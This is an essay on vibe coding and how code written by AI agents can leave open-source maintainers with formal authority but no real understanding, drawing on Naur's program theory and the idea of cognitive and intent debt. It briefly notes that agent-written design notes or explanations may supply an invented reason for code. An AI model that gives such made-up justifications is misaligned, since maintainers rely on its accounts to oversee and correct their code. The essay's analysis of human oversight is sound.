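# Vibe coding and the loss of developer oversight in large open-source projects

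## Vibe coding and how open-source projects control their code

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Examples include the Linux kernel, the file-transfer tool curl and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the web browser. In each project, a fairly small group of maintainers decides which code to accept. For most of the history of open source, they could assume that a person had written each line they received and so had understood it at least once. AI systems that write code have weakened that assumption. In the extreme case, known as vibe coding, a person has AI write code and accepts it without reading or understanding it. If someone adds a major feature to an established project this way, the maintainers may become responsible for software that none of them can explain.

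### The path of a change

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every file and its edit history, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Suppose a contributor, a programmer with no special standing in the project, wants to add support for a new compression format to a web server. The contributor copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can review before it becomes part of the project. The PR shows a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A big feature often starts before the PR, with a written proposal where people debate whether to add the feature at all.

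Automated checks then run. The main one is the test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and check that it behaves as it should. A large project may have thousands of them. If they pass, the change broke nothing the tests cover, but it may still have broken behavior that nobody thought to test, added a feature that doesn't belong in the project, or introduced code that nobody will be able to modify in five years.

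Those questions go to human reviewers, normally maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes into the project and are responsible for what it contains. A reviewer reads the diff, asks why the contributor chose this approach over another, and requests changes, sometimes over several rounds and several weeks. Once enough maintainers approve (each project sets its own number), one of them merges the PR, and the change goes out to users with the next release. Many large projects have a steering committee, such as Node.js's Technical Steering Committee, that settles disagreements between maintainers and sets general rules. In smaller projects, a founder often does this job alone.

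All of this depends on an expectation about what a PR is, which AI tools have begun to upset. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Sam Saffron, who helps maintain the forum software Discourse, says a PR is ready for review when its submitter has read every line, has run the tests and is willing to vouch for the code. Saffron calls anything less a prototype, a live demo that may be fun and even useful but shouldn't be submitted as a PR, not even as a draft. Saffron doesn't mind if AI wrote the code as long as a person vouches for it, but a reviewer can't always tell from the diff whether anyone does.

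### What "vibe coding" means

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. Willison (2025) reproduced the post in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy described giving in to the vibes until you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests aloud to a coding tool, accepted every change, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back in without comment. When the AI couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He wrote that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension, but he thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

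Karpathy's original post already described the loss of understanding. He didn't much care about it because nobody else depended on the result and he could throw it out after the weekend.

The term soon took on looser meanings. By late March 2025, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described it as a way for people who can't code to make apps and websites by writing prompts. The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026) defined it as creating software by describing it in plain English. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* defined it as quickly writing code with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind these tools. Under any of these definitions, a person may or may not have read the code, which is what a maintainer would most want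 to know. Karpathy's own examples also broadened. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he includes a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for a language model, among the things he vibe coded. He had AI write it in the programming language Rust, so he didn't have to adopt an existing library or learn Rust at that level.

Several programmers have tried to keep the term "vibe coding" narrow. Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on programming with AI, argued in March 2025 that it means only building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, drew the same boundary a year later but conceded that many people used the term for work in which programmers do review the code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complained that people now apply one label to both a weekend hack and a disciplined workflow. Karpathy also prefers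 the name "agentic engineering" for the disciplined version. In his anniversary post, reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), he describes programmers as hardly ever writing code directly. Instead, they direct coding agents and oversee their output. These agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until a task is done.

In AI-assisted coding, AI writes some or all of the code, and a person reads it, checks it and takes responsibility for it as they would for code they wrote themselves. Willison's rule in 2025 was not to commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else. Osmani asks for the same with each module.

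Some teams also hand much of the reviewing to AI. In a September post, Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, arguing that code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than human code. Cherny listed the company's guardrails: automated style rules, large numbers of tests, daily runs of programs that search for crashes, and automated code and security reviews. With this much checking, it would be unfair to call the practice vibe coding in Karpathy's careless sense. There is also a respectable argument that human reading was never the best check. In another post, Willison (2026) holds that the skill that counts is verifying a change with confidence, and that reading every line is only one way to do so. This is probably right about catching defects, but a person who verifies code without reading it may know that it works without understanding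 how.

These practices overlap in daily use. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admitted in May that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production software. He defended this by comparing the agent to another team in a big company. If that team hands over a service for resizing images, he reads the documentation, uses the service, and looks at its code only when something breaks. He acknowledged that a team, unlike an agent, has a reputation to lose and can answer for its work. The comparison has a further problem in open source, where the maintainers are the other team, the one everyone else goes to when its software breaks.

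Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, takes Willison's admission as typical. In this account, developers start by using AI as fancy autocomplete, move on to agents whose output they review in full, and then stop reviewing much of it. Generating code was never the slow part, so reviewing everything gives up most of the speed that made the tool attractive. This argument and Willison's admission don't show how many developers have reached the last stage. They do suggest that where a project allows AI-assisted coding but forbids vibe coding, developers can break the rule gradually and in private.

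*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), a much-discussed paper, uses "vibe coding" in yet another sense and makes an economic argument. It argues that when AI agents choose and assemble open-source packages, users stop reading documentation, filing bug reports and noticing who made the software, and that many maintainers earn their income or reputation from that attention. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, reported that revenue was down close to 80% while the toolkit was more popular than ever. In the paper's model, if 70% of users go through AI and bring maintainers nothing, the reward per user falls by 70% while software becomes only about 12% cheaper to develop, so fewer people start projects and share them. The result depends on borrowed numbers, including one from a study of video game consoles. The model also doesn't address how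 well developers understand their code, because it treats each project's team as a single decision-maker.

### Oversight in a large, old project

Maintainers stand to lose oversight, which is the ability to explain what the code does and why, predict the effect of a change, and refuse or correct changes based on that understanding. A maintainer who can merge or reject changes but can't explain the code has formal authority without oversight. The computer scientist Peter Naur called the knowledge behind this ability program theory, and some programmers now say a team has cognitive debt when it has less of this knowledge than its work requires.

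Losing oversight may do little harm on a small project. The programmer Steve Krouse, in a July 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), called vibe coding perfect for prototypes, because old code is a burden only to people who have to maintain it. His worst case was a non-programmer who vibe codes a large project and intends to maintain it. When it breaks, the owner can only ask the AI for a fix they won't understand either, which Krouse compared to paying off one credit card with another. Maintainers of large open-source projects can program, but they also have to keep their projects going. An article excerpted in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, as saying that writing code the first time "was never the problem for any project". The hard part is fixing it over the years, and people who don't understand the code have to rely on AI for that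 too.

This is harder in old projects, which depend on design rules that nobody wrote down. A developer may have added a seemingly redundant check after another company's software sent malformed data and crashed thousands of servers. The commit message may say only "fix edge case", and the developer may have since changed jobs. If a newcomer, human or AI, then deletes the check as clutter, the change may well pass every test.

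The harm from such a mistake depends on how many other projects build on the code. Most projects have no dependents. Koren and colleagues count 13.4 million JavaScript repositories on GitHub, but only 392,828 projects that ever appear as a dependency of another. Large projects are among those with the most dependents, including programs their maintainers have never heard of. These programs sometimes rely on undocumented quirks, so predicting the effect of a change requires remembering what went wrong before as well as reading the code.

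That memory is scattered across many people, and nobody knows all of a large codebase. Many maintainers are volunteers, and others work for employers with their own priorities. They live in different time zones, come and go, and usually have no manager who can order them to spend a month learning a neglected part of the code. One person may understand the networking code and two the build system, so the project has oversight only in the sense that there is someone to ask about most questions. Even before AI wrote any code, many projects had parts that no one understood well, typically because the only expert had left. A fair test of AI-written code should therefore compare it with this partial oversight, not with a project whose maintainers knew everything.

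### Strangers' submissions and maintainers' own work

AI-written code gets into a project in two ways, and they put oversight at risk differently.

Vibe-coded work may come from strangers. This route has had most of the publicity because of the flood of AI slop, low-quality AI-generated submissions that aren't worth the effort of reviewing. The writer Nadia Eghbal, whom Willison (2025) quotes, uses the more general term "extractive contributions" for submissions that take more effort to review and merge than they give back. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* gives an example from Craig McLuckie, co-founder of the company Stacklok. His team used to label easy tasks "good first issue" to attract engineers who might grow into regular contributors. Now the label attracts many vibe-coded pull requests in less than a day.

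Code from strangers first takes up maintainers' time. They still understand the code they already have, and they can reject contributions. More slowly, it harms the supply of future maintainers. According to *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a newcomer used to build up knowledge of a project by working on it and might one day become a trusted maintainer, whereas someone who runs a tool on the code may learn nothing from having a PR accepted. Code that nobody understands gets into the project this way only if a reviewer accepts it, out of fatigue or because it looks fine.

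Maintainers also use AI themselves. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, bans contributors who submit AI code without approval, but InfoQ quotes Hashimoto as saying that "many of our maintainers use AI daily". The two positions are consistent, since Hashimoto trusts the maintainers to know what they are merging. Steve Ruiz of the drawing tool tldraw went further and automatically closes every PR from outside. Ruiz saw little reason to take code from outsiders once it had become easy to produce. Closing outside PRs protects reviewers' time, but it also leaves a larger share of a project's new code to insiders and their agents.

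The safeguards are weaker for insiders. Colleagues have learned to trust a maintainer over years, so they tend to read a maintainer's PR less suspiciously, and it's more likely to be a major feature than a typo fix. More importantly, the project relies on the maintainer to answer questions about the code. When an outside contributor doesn't understand their own submission, a maintainer can compensate by reading it carefully, but if the maintainer who merged a subsystem never understood it, there may be no one who does, and nothing in the repository will show this.

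The usual measures of project health won't reveal a loss of oversight. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source repositories before and after they adopted coding agents and found no evidence of a broad decline in code quality. That is reassuring about defects, at least in small projects. The median number of bug-labeled issues was zero both before and after adoption, so the typical repository in the study was probably much smaller than a project like Node.js. But the study looked at measures such as bug fixes, bug reports, testing activity and the results of automated checks, and a project could do well on all of them while its maintainers understood less and less of the code.

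## What it means to understand a codebase

Maintainers can lose their understanding of a program even when its code hasn't changed, so that understanding must exist outside the code. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that it exists in the programmers' heads. He called it a theory, meaning knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world, and he considered it the main thing programmers produce, with code and documentation secondary.

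### What a theory lets a programmer do

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In Naur's example from Newton's mechanics, students who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration don't have the theory until they see how it applies to a pendulum and a planet, and can spot similar cases. Naur thought people recognize such similarities the way they recognize faces, and that no list of rules could replace this ability.

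A programmer who has the theory of a program can, according to Naur, do three things that go beyond anything in its documentation:

- explain how the program relates to the world, including which real-world activity each part of the code handles
- explain why each part is the way it is
- respond constructively when someone wants the program to do something new, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does

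Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler. Group B wanted to extend its language slightly and run it on a different computer, so it arranged to get A's code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice. Although Group B was highly motivated, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, and it overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Members of A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that all sorts of additions had made it ineffective.

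He also described a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's troubleshooters had worked on it full time since its design, and they diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Programmers at individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the troubleshooters cleared up easily.

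Both stories come from Naur's own experience or from people he had spoken to. They show that good documents weren't enough for these readers. Naur also claimed that no document could ever be enough, which the stories don't show.

The compiler story also shows why passing tests don't prove that a change fits the program's theory. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Naur observed that some of these ways extend the theory naturally while others are foreign patches, and that only someone who has the theory can tell them apart. A reviewer who lacks it may accept either kind of change.

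### Whether a dead program can come back

Naur wrote of the life, death and revival of programs. In his account, a program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team dissolves, though it may keep running and producing useful results. People notice the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

In a revival, a new team rebuilds a program's theory. Naur called this "strictly impossible" from documentation alone, but then softened the claim, saying that teams should attempt revival only in exceptional situations, that it is very costly, and that the new theory may not match the old code. He preferred that the new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh. He thought newcomers to a living program need to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student needs a teacher.

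This is the most disputed part of Naur's argument. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke agrees that the theory matters more than the code, but thinks Naur overstated the case for starting again, at least with large programs. Large open-source projects would also find it hard to start again, because other software relies on quirks of the old code that a new version wouldn't reproduce. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) rejects Naur's premise and argues that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively.

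In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) argues that code can hold knowledge that nobody has in their head, and that it has an advantage over prose because a machine can check it. One of his examples is a made-up program for calculating radiation doses, which contains a constant that a programmer measured on the treatment machine, a note of the date, and a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the result is off by 2% or more. Anyone can find out where the constant came from. But the program doesn't record why the limit is 2%, which a programmer would want to know before loosening it.

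Coding agents can now revive software in a more literal sense. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten tasks with scientific software that no longer ran because its dependencies had changed, its build system was out of date or the researchers had deleted a core module. The strongest model, Fable 5.1, completed each task in at least one run, but succeeded in only two of six recorded runs with the molecule viewer PyMOL. Hidden tests checked that the restored software behaved as it should. The programs Naur called dead still ran, and by his definition this software is alive again only if a team can explain it and change it sensibly, which the tests didn't measure. The AI rewrite of Bun, another program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, raises the same issue for an entire codebase.

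### Four debts

Since the 1990s, programmers have used "technical debt" to mean the future work that shortcuts in code create. Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, popularized "cognitive debt" with a February 2026 blog post about lost understanding. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she then added intent debt to make a "triple debt model". Other writers use "comprehension debt", a term that *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits to Jason Gorman.

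| Debt | What is missing | Where it resides |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code that is easy to change | The code |
| Cognitive | Enough shared understanding for the team's work | The team |
| Comprehension | Enough understanding for one developer's work | The individual |
| Intent | The goals, constraints and reasons behind the code | The written record |

Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students could hardly make a simple change without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They hadn't written down their reasons either, so they had intent debt as well as cognitive debt. This evidence is thin because it concerns a single team, the diagnosis is their teacher's, and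 there was no comparison with a team that worked just as fast without AI. Storey also allows that the code may have been messy too.

Writers use "comprehension debt" and "cognitive debt" in different ways. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses both terms for the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) uses the term "individual cognitive debt" and cites a brain-activity study of essay writers that used "cognitive debt" to mean a loss of mental engagement instead. One developer's gap is worth distinguishing from the team's, because colleagues can often make up for what one person doesn't know.

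Osmani thinks developers usually choose to take on technical debt, whereas comprehension debt builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another PR was waiting. But *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found teams that knowingly put off understanding the code as long as it ran.

Storey's paper describes cognitive debt as an erosion of understanding, which doesn't quite fit a vibe-coded feature that nobody may have understood to begin with. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), which Storey co-authored, reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. It defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding that their current or future work requires, which fits such a feature better.

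On this definition, incomplete understanding does no harm until the work requires more. Maintainers can safely know little about the inside of a module that never has to change. A project's cognitive debt can rise suddenly even if nobody forgets anything, for example when a researcher reports a security hole in that module. Maintainers can also reduce the debt without learning anything, by dropping a feature they don't understand. The definition's weak point is the phrase "current or future", because nobody knows exactly what future work will require, so a team can't add up its cognitive debt in advance. Oertel and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the gap for one specific task at a time, which makes it measurable but leaves out the tasks nobody has thought of.

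### A cache that nobody can explain

In an invented example, a coding agent writes a cache for an open-source web server. The cache stores finished pages, and parts of pages such as price lists, so that the server doesn't have to build them again for each visitor. Once a minute, a cleanup routine sorts the old entries by the length of their web address and removes the longest first, so "/shop/prices" goes before "/shop". The contributor who submits the code hasn't read it and doesn't know about the sorting. The reviewer notices the sorting, finds it odd but harmless, and approves the pull request because every test passes. The tests check that old entries are removed, but not in what order.

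The code is tidy, so it carries little technical debt. It has intent debt from the merge onward, because no comment, test or commit message records the reason for the order. The contributor and the reviewer both have comprehension debt. The team has cognitive debt because no other maintainer knows the reason either, though this causes no problems for a year.

Then a company with a million cached pages reports that its server freezes for half a second every minute. A maintainer quickly traces the freeze to the sorting. Removing the sorting is a one-line change, and all the tests still pass. Whether this is a good fix depends on why the sorting is there.

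The cleanup may remove "/shop/prices" before "/shop" by accident, following a pattern the model picked up from other code. But there could be a good reason for this order. The server builds "/shop" partly from "/shop/prices". If the cleanup removed "/shop" first, a visitor who arrived before the old price list was gone would make the server rebuild the page from that list, and the outdated prices would stay up for another minute.

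A maintainer who knew that could look for a more efficient way to remove parts before pages. One who didn't might delete the sorting and bring back stale prices, a bug that could surface months later without anyone connecting it to the fix. The cautious alternative is to keep the sorting and work around it, which is how programs end up as the compiler in Naur's story did after ten years.

The maintainer can also ask a model, which will probably give a plausible reason and perhaps the right one, but if it has only the code to go on, its answer is also a guess. Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, calls this missing intent the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce for you. The maintainer can still test the guess by removing the sorting and checking what happens to a page made of parts. That might take an afternoon, and it would show what the order does, but not whether anybody wanted it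 or whether other programs now rely on it. A one-line comment at the time of the merge would have avoided most of this work. A feature of many thousands of lines may contain hundreds of similar choices.

### Hard cases

Human developers leave the same kind of puzzle behind when they quit a project. *The Missing Stop Sign* (Storey, 2026) compares unrecorded intent to Irish crossroads without stop signs, where locals knew who had right of way and only drivers from out of town got into trouble. While the developer who wrote a piece of code is still around, a project can have high intent debt but almost no cognitive debt, because others can ask them about it. Once that developer leaves, the team may have cognitive debt too, even if the code hasn't changed.

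Almost every project depends on third-party code that its maintainers have never read. Goedecke points out that even programmers who know every line of their own system may know little about its dependencies or the operating system underneath. If all unread code counted as debt, every project would have a great deal of it. Under the definition by Tavantzis and colleagues, library code needn't count, because using a library usually requires knowing only what it does, while its own maintainers look after its internals. This works only if those maintainers understand their library. If they vibe coded it, the projects that depend on it have a gap in understanding that they can't easily see.

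Suppose only one maintainer understands a feature. Everyone else has comprehension debt, but the team can still answer questions about the feature. Tavantzis and colleagues say that gaps in one person's knowledge become a problem only when nobody else on the team covers them. Storey lists a low "bus factor" among the signs of cognitive debt, meaning that very few people truly understand the system and the rest worry about what would happen if they left. Both can be right, because the team understands enough for today's work but could lose that understanding if the maintainer left. Oversight is already weaker than it looks, though, because nobody else can properly judge the maintainer's proposed changes to the feature.

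Naur's group B had something close to clean, documented code that nobody could explain. Storey (2026) warns in *three threats to meaning* that too many written "signs" can make a system harder to interpret, especially for people who understood it poorly to begin with. A coding agent can write fifty pages of design notes in minutes, but a team that doesn't absorb them still has all of its cognitive debt. If an agent produced the notes from the finished cache, they may describe the sorting perfectly but give no reason for it, or an invented one, so the team's intent debt may remain too. Storey also cautions that such documents give the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect. To check understanding, it is better to ask a maintainer to plan a change and predict its effects than to rely on the documents.

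### When the author is a model

Developers have long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied code from programming forums, and Storey doesn't claim that cognitive debt is new. In a follow-up post, Storey discusses the objection from Michael Würsch and others that losing track of a system is simply bad engineering, which clear specifications and rigorous reviews should prevent. Storey agrees in principle. But AI has made code so easy to add that, in Storey's view, even disciplined teams now have to restrain themselves deliberately.

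An immediate gap in understanding seems new, because developers used to lose their grasp of their own code mainly by forgetting it. Oertel and colleagues, who ran one of several experiments that try to measure the effect, note that developers who use language models can fail to understand code they have only just produced. Storey quotes Simon Willison in a slide, who had generated entire features by prompting, without reviewing them, and found himself "getting lost in my own projects".

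In Naur's terms, a vibe-coded feature that nobody has ever understood is dead from the start, however well it runs. One objection is that the model might have the theory. The programmer who writes as Dave (2025) argues in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* that this is impossible, because language models learn only from the texts that people produce while building theories, and such a text is never the theory itself in Ryle's sense. Goedecke replies that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works, which the agents test and revise. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million-line codebase without building a theory of it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that simple probes of a model's internal states could recover properties of the program it was editing, and even of versions it hadn't written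 yet. This suggests that agents keep track of a program as they work, but Naur also requires a programmer to be able to justify the program.

Maintainers may care less about this dispute than about what remains after an agent's session ends. Goedecke concedes that agents can't retain their theories and have to start from scratch every time. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues says that a senior engineer's understanding survives their departure in memory, notes and chat history, whereas an AI session's knowledge is lost when the session ends.

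That loss is partly avoidable. Agents' logs record what they ran and what they observed, and Monperrus analyzed 29,260 of them. Human authors rarely leave records this detailed. If the web server project had kept the log of the session that produced the cache, the maintainer could have searched it for mentions of the sorting. But if the agent chose the order without comment, the log won't contain a reason either.

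Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests keeping the specification as the lasting record and regenerating the code when needed. In his demonstration, a coding agent built from a 926-word specification correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. This resembles Naur's advice to discard the code of a dead program, except that Naur wanted the new team to build a theory along the way. Regenerating the code would also be risky for a large, old project. Osmani notes that no specification settles every edge case, so two engineers who follow the same one will produce systems that behave differently. A regenerated web server might expire cache entries in a different order, though nobody chose the change.

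Developers can use a lot of AI and still understand their project's code. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that people who delegate heavily can keep their debt low by checking, explaining and maintaining the result, while a single opaque but critical component can create a large debt. Goedecke, for example, takes a quick look at what his agents produce and rejects about 80% of it because it doesn't fit his mental model of the system. Only about 10% ends up in a PR. He admits this mental model is less detailed than when he wrote every line himself. Without it, he would have little except the tests to judge the agents' code by.

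## The argument that AI-written features erode maintainers' understanding

Critics of AI-written code usually give one or two reasons why it costs a project its oversight. Together, their reasons form an argument with five premises:

1. Changing a program safely over many years takes people who hold its program theory.
2. Writing code builds that theory better than reading finished code does.
3. AI produces code faster than people can absorb it.
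4. The gap in understanding stays hidden as long as the tests pass.
5. Rebuilding lost understanding is slow, and people who lack it can't judge the AI that is supposed to replace it.

If all five premises are true, the maintainers of a project that relies on AI for major features lose oversight of it and keep only their formal authority. Naur supplied the first premise in 1985, and programmers who work with coding agents have supplied much of the rest. Several of these programmers use agents every day and like using them.

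### Premise 1: Safe change needs people who hold the theory

Naur thought people were wrong to expect software to be cheap to change just because its text is easy to edit. He pointed out that nobody expects to modify a car cheaply, and that demolishing a building and starting again often costs less than modifying it. Editing a program's text is easy, but working out what to change requires understanding the program's theory.

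But nobody has ever understood a large system as a whole. In *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Lorin Hochstein quotes the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20% of people know how their telephone works. Bucciarelli wondered whether anyone, including the sociologist, knew about all of call routing, echo suppression, satellites and the phone company's financing. Hochstein expects AI to make matters worse, but notes that engineers have long worked with partial knowledge.

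Goedecke's *In defense of not understanding your codebase* offers a similar defense. He thinks a stable team can fully understand a small codebase, but that in a huge one with high turnover, everyone works from a partly wrong theory. A competent engineer there makes an educated guess and deals with the consequences. In *Nobody knows how large software products work*, he writes that some companies have no employee who can answer a question as simple as how many plans they offer without investigating.

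Simon Wardley, who writes about business strategy, agreed in a comment under Hochstein's post that no individual understands everything, but said this had never been the problem. An executive who doesn't look at code relies on a chain of people who do, such as the senior developers who review the juniors' work. The executive delegates attention, but the comprehension still exists somewhere in the chain, or someone can at least recover it. With AI-generated code, Wardley wrote, "There is no chain", because developers delegate the comprehension as well.

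Another commenter described such a chain. In 1977, a team of programmers building an early digital telephone switch knew little about a century of analog signaling, so the company lent them a veteran telephone engineer named George. All day, programmers went to his office with questions such as what happens after three off-hooks and an on-hook, and he answered after thinking for a bit or checking his binders. No one on the team needed to understand the whole switch, because they could get an answer about any part of it.

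Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it requires anyone to understand the whole program. A more defensible version is that for each part of the program that may have to change, the project needs someone who understands it or could learn it soon enough. The companies Goedecke describes can meet this condition by ordering an employee to investigate. A volunteer project usually can't order anyone to do so, so it depends more on what its people already know.

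Goedecke's other point is harder to answer. He lists things that make a theory harder to maintain, including letting other people write code in your codebase, complying with accessibility laws, upgrading software for security and allowing colleagues to quit. Nobody wants to ban these, so understanding must be one value among several, and a project can sometimes trade it for another. The premise can still be true, since something can be necessary without outranking everything else, but maintainers can't use it to decide how much understanding a given feature is worth.

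### Premise 2: Writing builds the theory better than reading

A developer who writes a cache has to decide the order in which old entries expire, but one who only reads the finished code may not notice that there was a decision to make. Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing and formal methods, argues that building by hand forces developers to confront such decisions, while with AI they see only the surface of the result. Several experiments have examined how much this matters in practice by comparing people who wrote code with people who had AI write it.

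However, maintainers have always merged code that other people wrote. In a large project, a senior maintainer may read far more code than they write. If reading is a poor way to build a theory of the code, these projects have long been maintained by people who understand them poorly, and AI-written code changes little.

In *The Tower Keeps Rising*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the web framework Flask, recalls that if he wanted to change a colleague's storage layer, he usually had to read their code and ask them questions. Sometimes the two of them had to work out again why the system was the way it was. Ronacher thinks this friction helped keep a team's understanding shared. With AI agents, one developer can add a login system, another can add caching and a third can rebuild the database without having to talk to each other.

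On this view, it matters less who typed the code than whether reviewers can talk to someone who understands it. Mozilla.ai tries to make sure they can in its project any-llm. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating* (2026) explains that contributors may submit a fully AI-generated PR if they disclose it. They also tick a box to confirm that they understand the code, and the project asks them to answer reviewers themselves instead of pasting in an AI's replies. If contributors comply, merging their code is much like merging a colleague's, but they can tick the box without understanding the code. Maintainers also lost access to contributors before AI, when many disappeared after the merge and left them with only what they had learned from reading the code.

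A programmer may also hold the theory of code they didn't write. Willison quotes Graham Dumpleton, who started mod_wsgi, a tool for running Python web applications, 20 years ago. AI wrote all the code and documentation in wrapture, Dumpleton's new library for testing and tracing Python programs. He rejects the label "vibe coding" because he knew exactly what the result needed to be. He credits "twenty years of getting things wrong with mod_wsgi" for his sense of what isn't good enough yet in his next project, a web server called Muru.

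Dumpleton very likely does understand his libraries, but he acquired his judgment over two decades of building and maintaining this kind of software, mostly before agents existed. His case shows that an expert can apply existing knowledge through AI, but not whether a successor who had only ever directed agents would acquire the same knowledge. If premise 2 is true, the effect should be greatest for new maintainers and for experts who move into parts of a program they don't know.

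Writing code may also not be the only active way to learn how it works. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026), Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes moving a personal website to an unfamiliar framework with a script that Claude had written. Litt found the script very hard to review, could only guess that it looked about right, and so had Claude build a control panel for carrying out the move step by step, with the old and new sites running side by side. Litt reports gaining an understanding similar to what doing the job by hand would have given, in much less time. This is one person's impression of a small project, but it suggests that understanding comes from working actively with the code, which doesn't have to mean typing it.

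### Premise 3: AI produces code faster than people can absorb it

Senior engineers used to be able to review code faster than junior engineers could write it. Osmani argues that with AI, a junior engineer can generate code faster than a senior engineer can critically audit it. In slides for an April talk, Ronacher (mitsuhiko, 2026) warned that agents let a team accumulate as much debt in days as used to take months.

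Projects don't have to merge code as fast as AI can write it. Many open-source projects have no delivery deadline, and maintainers can leave a PR open until they understand it. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Litt has AI write a five-question quiz about each change as a "speed regulator", and doesn't send the code to anyone else before passing the quiz.

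Christine Lemmer-Webber, an editor of ActivityPub, the standard that connects Mastodon servers, predicts that this kind of discipline won't last. In a Mastodon post on August 31, 2026, Lemmer-Webber (2026) accepted using AI to find bugs but objected to generating code that nobody in a community fully understands. Lemmer-Webber told developers who promise to be responsible about it that they won't be able to keep up or to justify the time that such careful review takes. They will "slip" and "eventually embrace not knowing," Lemmer-Webber wrote, as will everyone around them.

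Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on largely automated industrial plants offers one explanation for why careful people might slip. Automation took over the easy, regular parts of the job, so operators lost the routine practice that had kept their skills sharp. They still had to stay alert while nothing happened and step in suddenly when something went wrong. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Vivek Haldar, who is otherwise optimistic about AI, thinks that imperfect coding agents put programmers in exactly this position. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a reviewer can take a week over a PR and an operator may have only minutes. But staying alert is just as hard for a reviewer reading another plausible diff after dozens that were fine.

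So far the evidence for Lemmer-Webber's prediction consists of individual cases. Willison's admission fits it well, but Goedecke still rejects most of what his agents produce. Lemmer-Webber also gave no timeframe, so a developer who is still careful may not have slipped yet. Researchers could test the prediction by following a group of reviewers for a year or two and regularly asking them to explain what they had merged.

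The prediction applies to groups as well as individuals. A careful reviewer looks slow next to colleagues who have stopped reading the code, and may find it hard to defend the extra hours. A project-wide rule could help, since nobody would have to justify their slowness alone. Lemmer-Webber regrets that the community didn't take such a stand collectively when it could have.

### Premise 4: The gap stays hidden while the tests pass

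In the Biblical story, the builders of Babel had to stop once they no longer understood one another. Ronacher observes that software teams with agents can keep building without a shared understanding, because every developer has an agent that will explain one part of the code and make any local change to it. Nothing fails immediately, so nobody notices the loss.

Maintainers may not need to understand the code as well as they used to if tests and specifications can keep it working. This argument is particularly strong for old projects, because maintainers who fix a bug often add a test to make sure it doesn't come back. After twenty years, the test suite may cover more past failures than any maintainer can remember. Willison quotes Paul Dix on the AI rewrite of Bun. Dix argues that with a verification system and proper direction, AI can keep refining highly complex software "until it just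 works".

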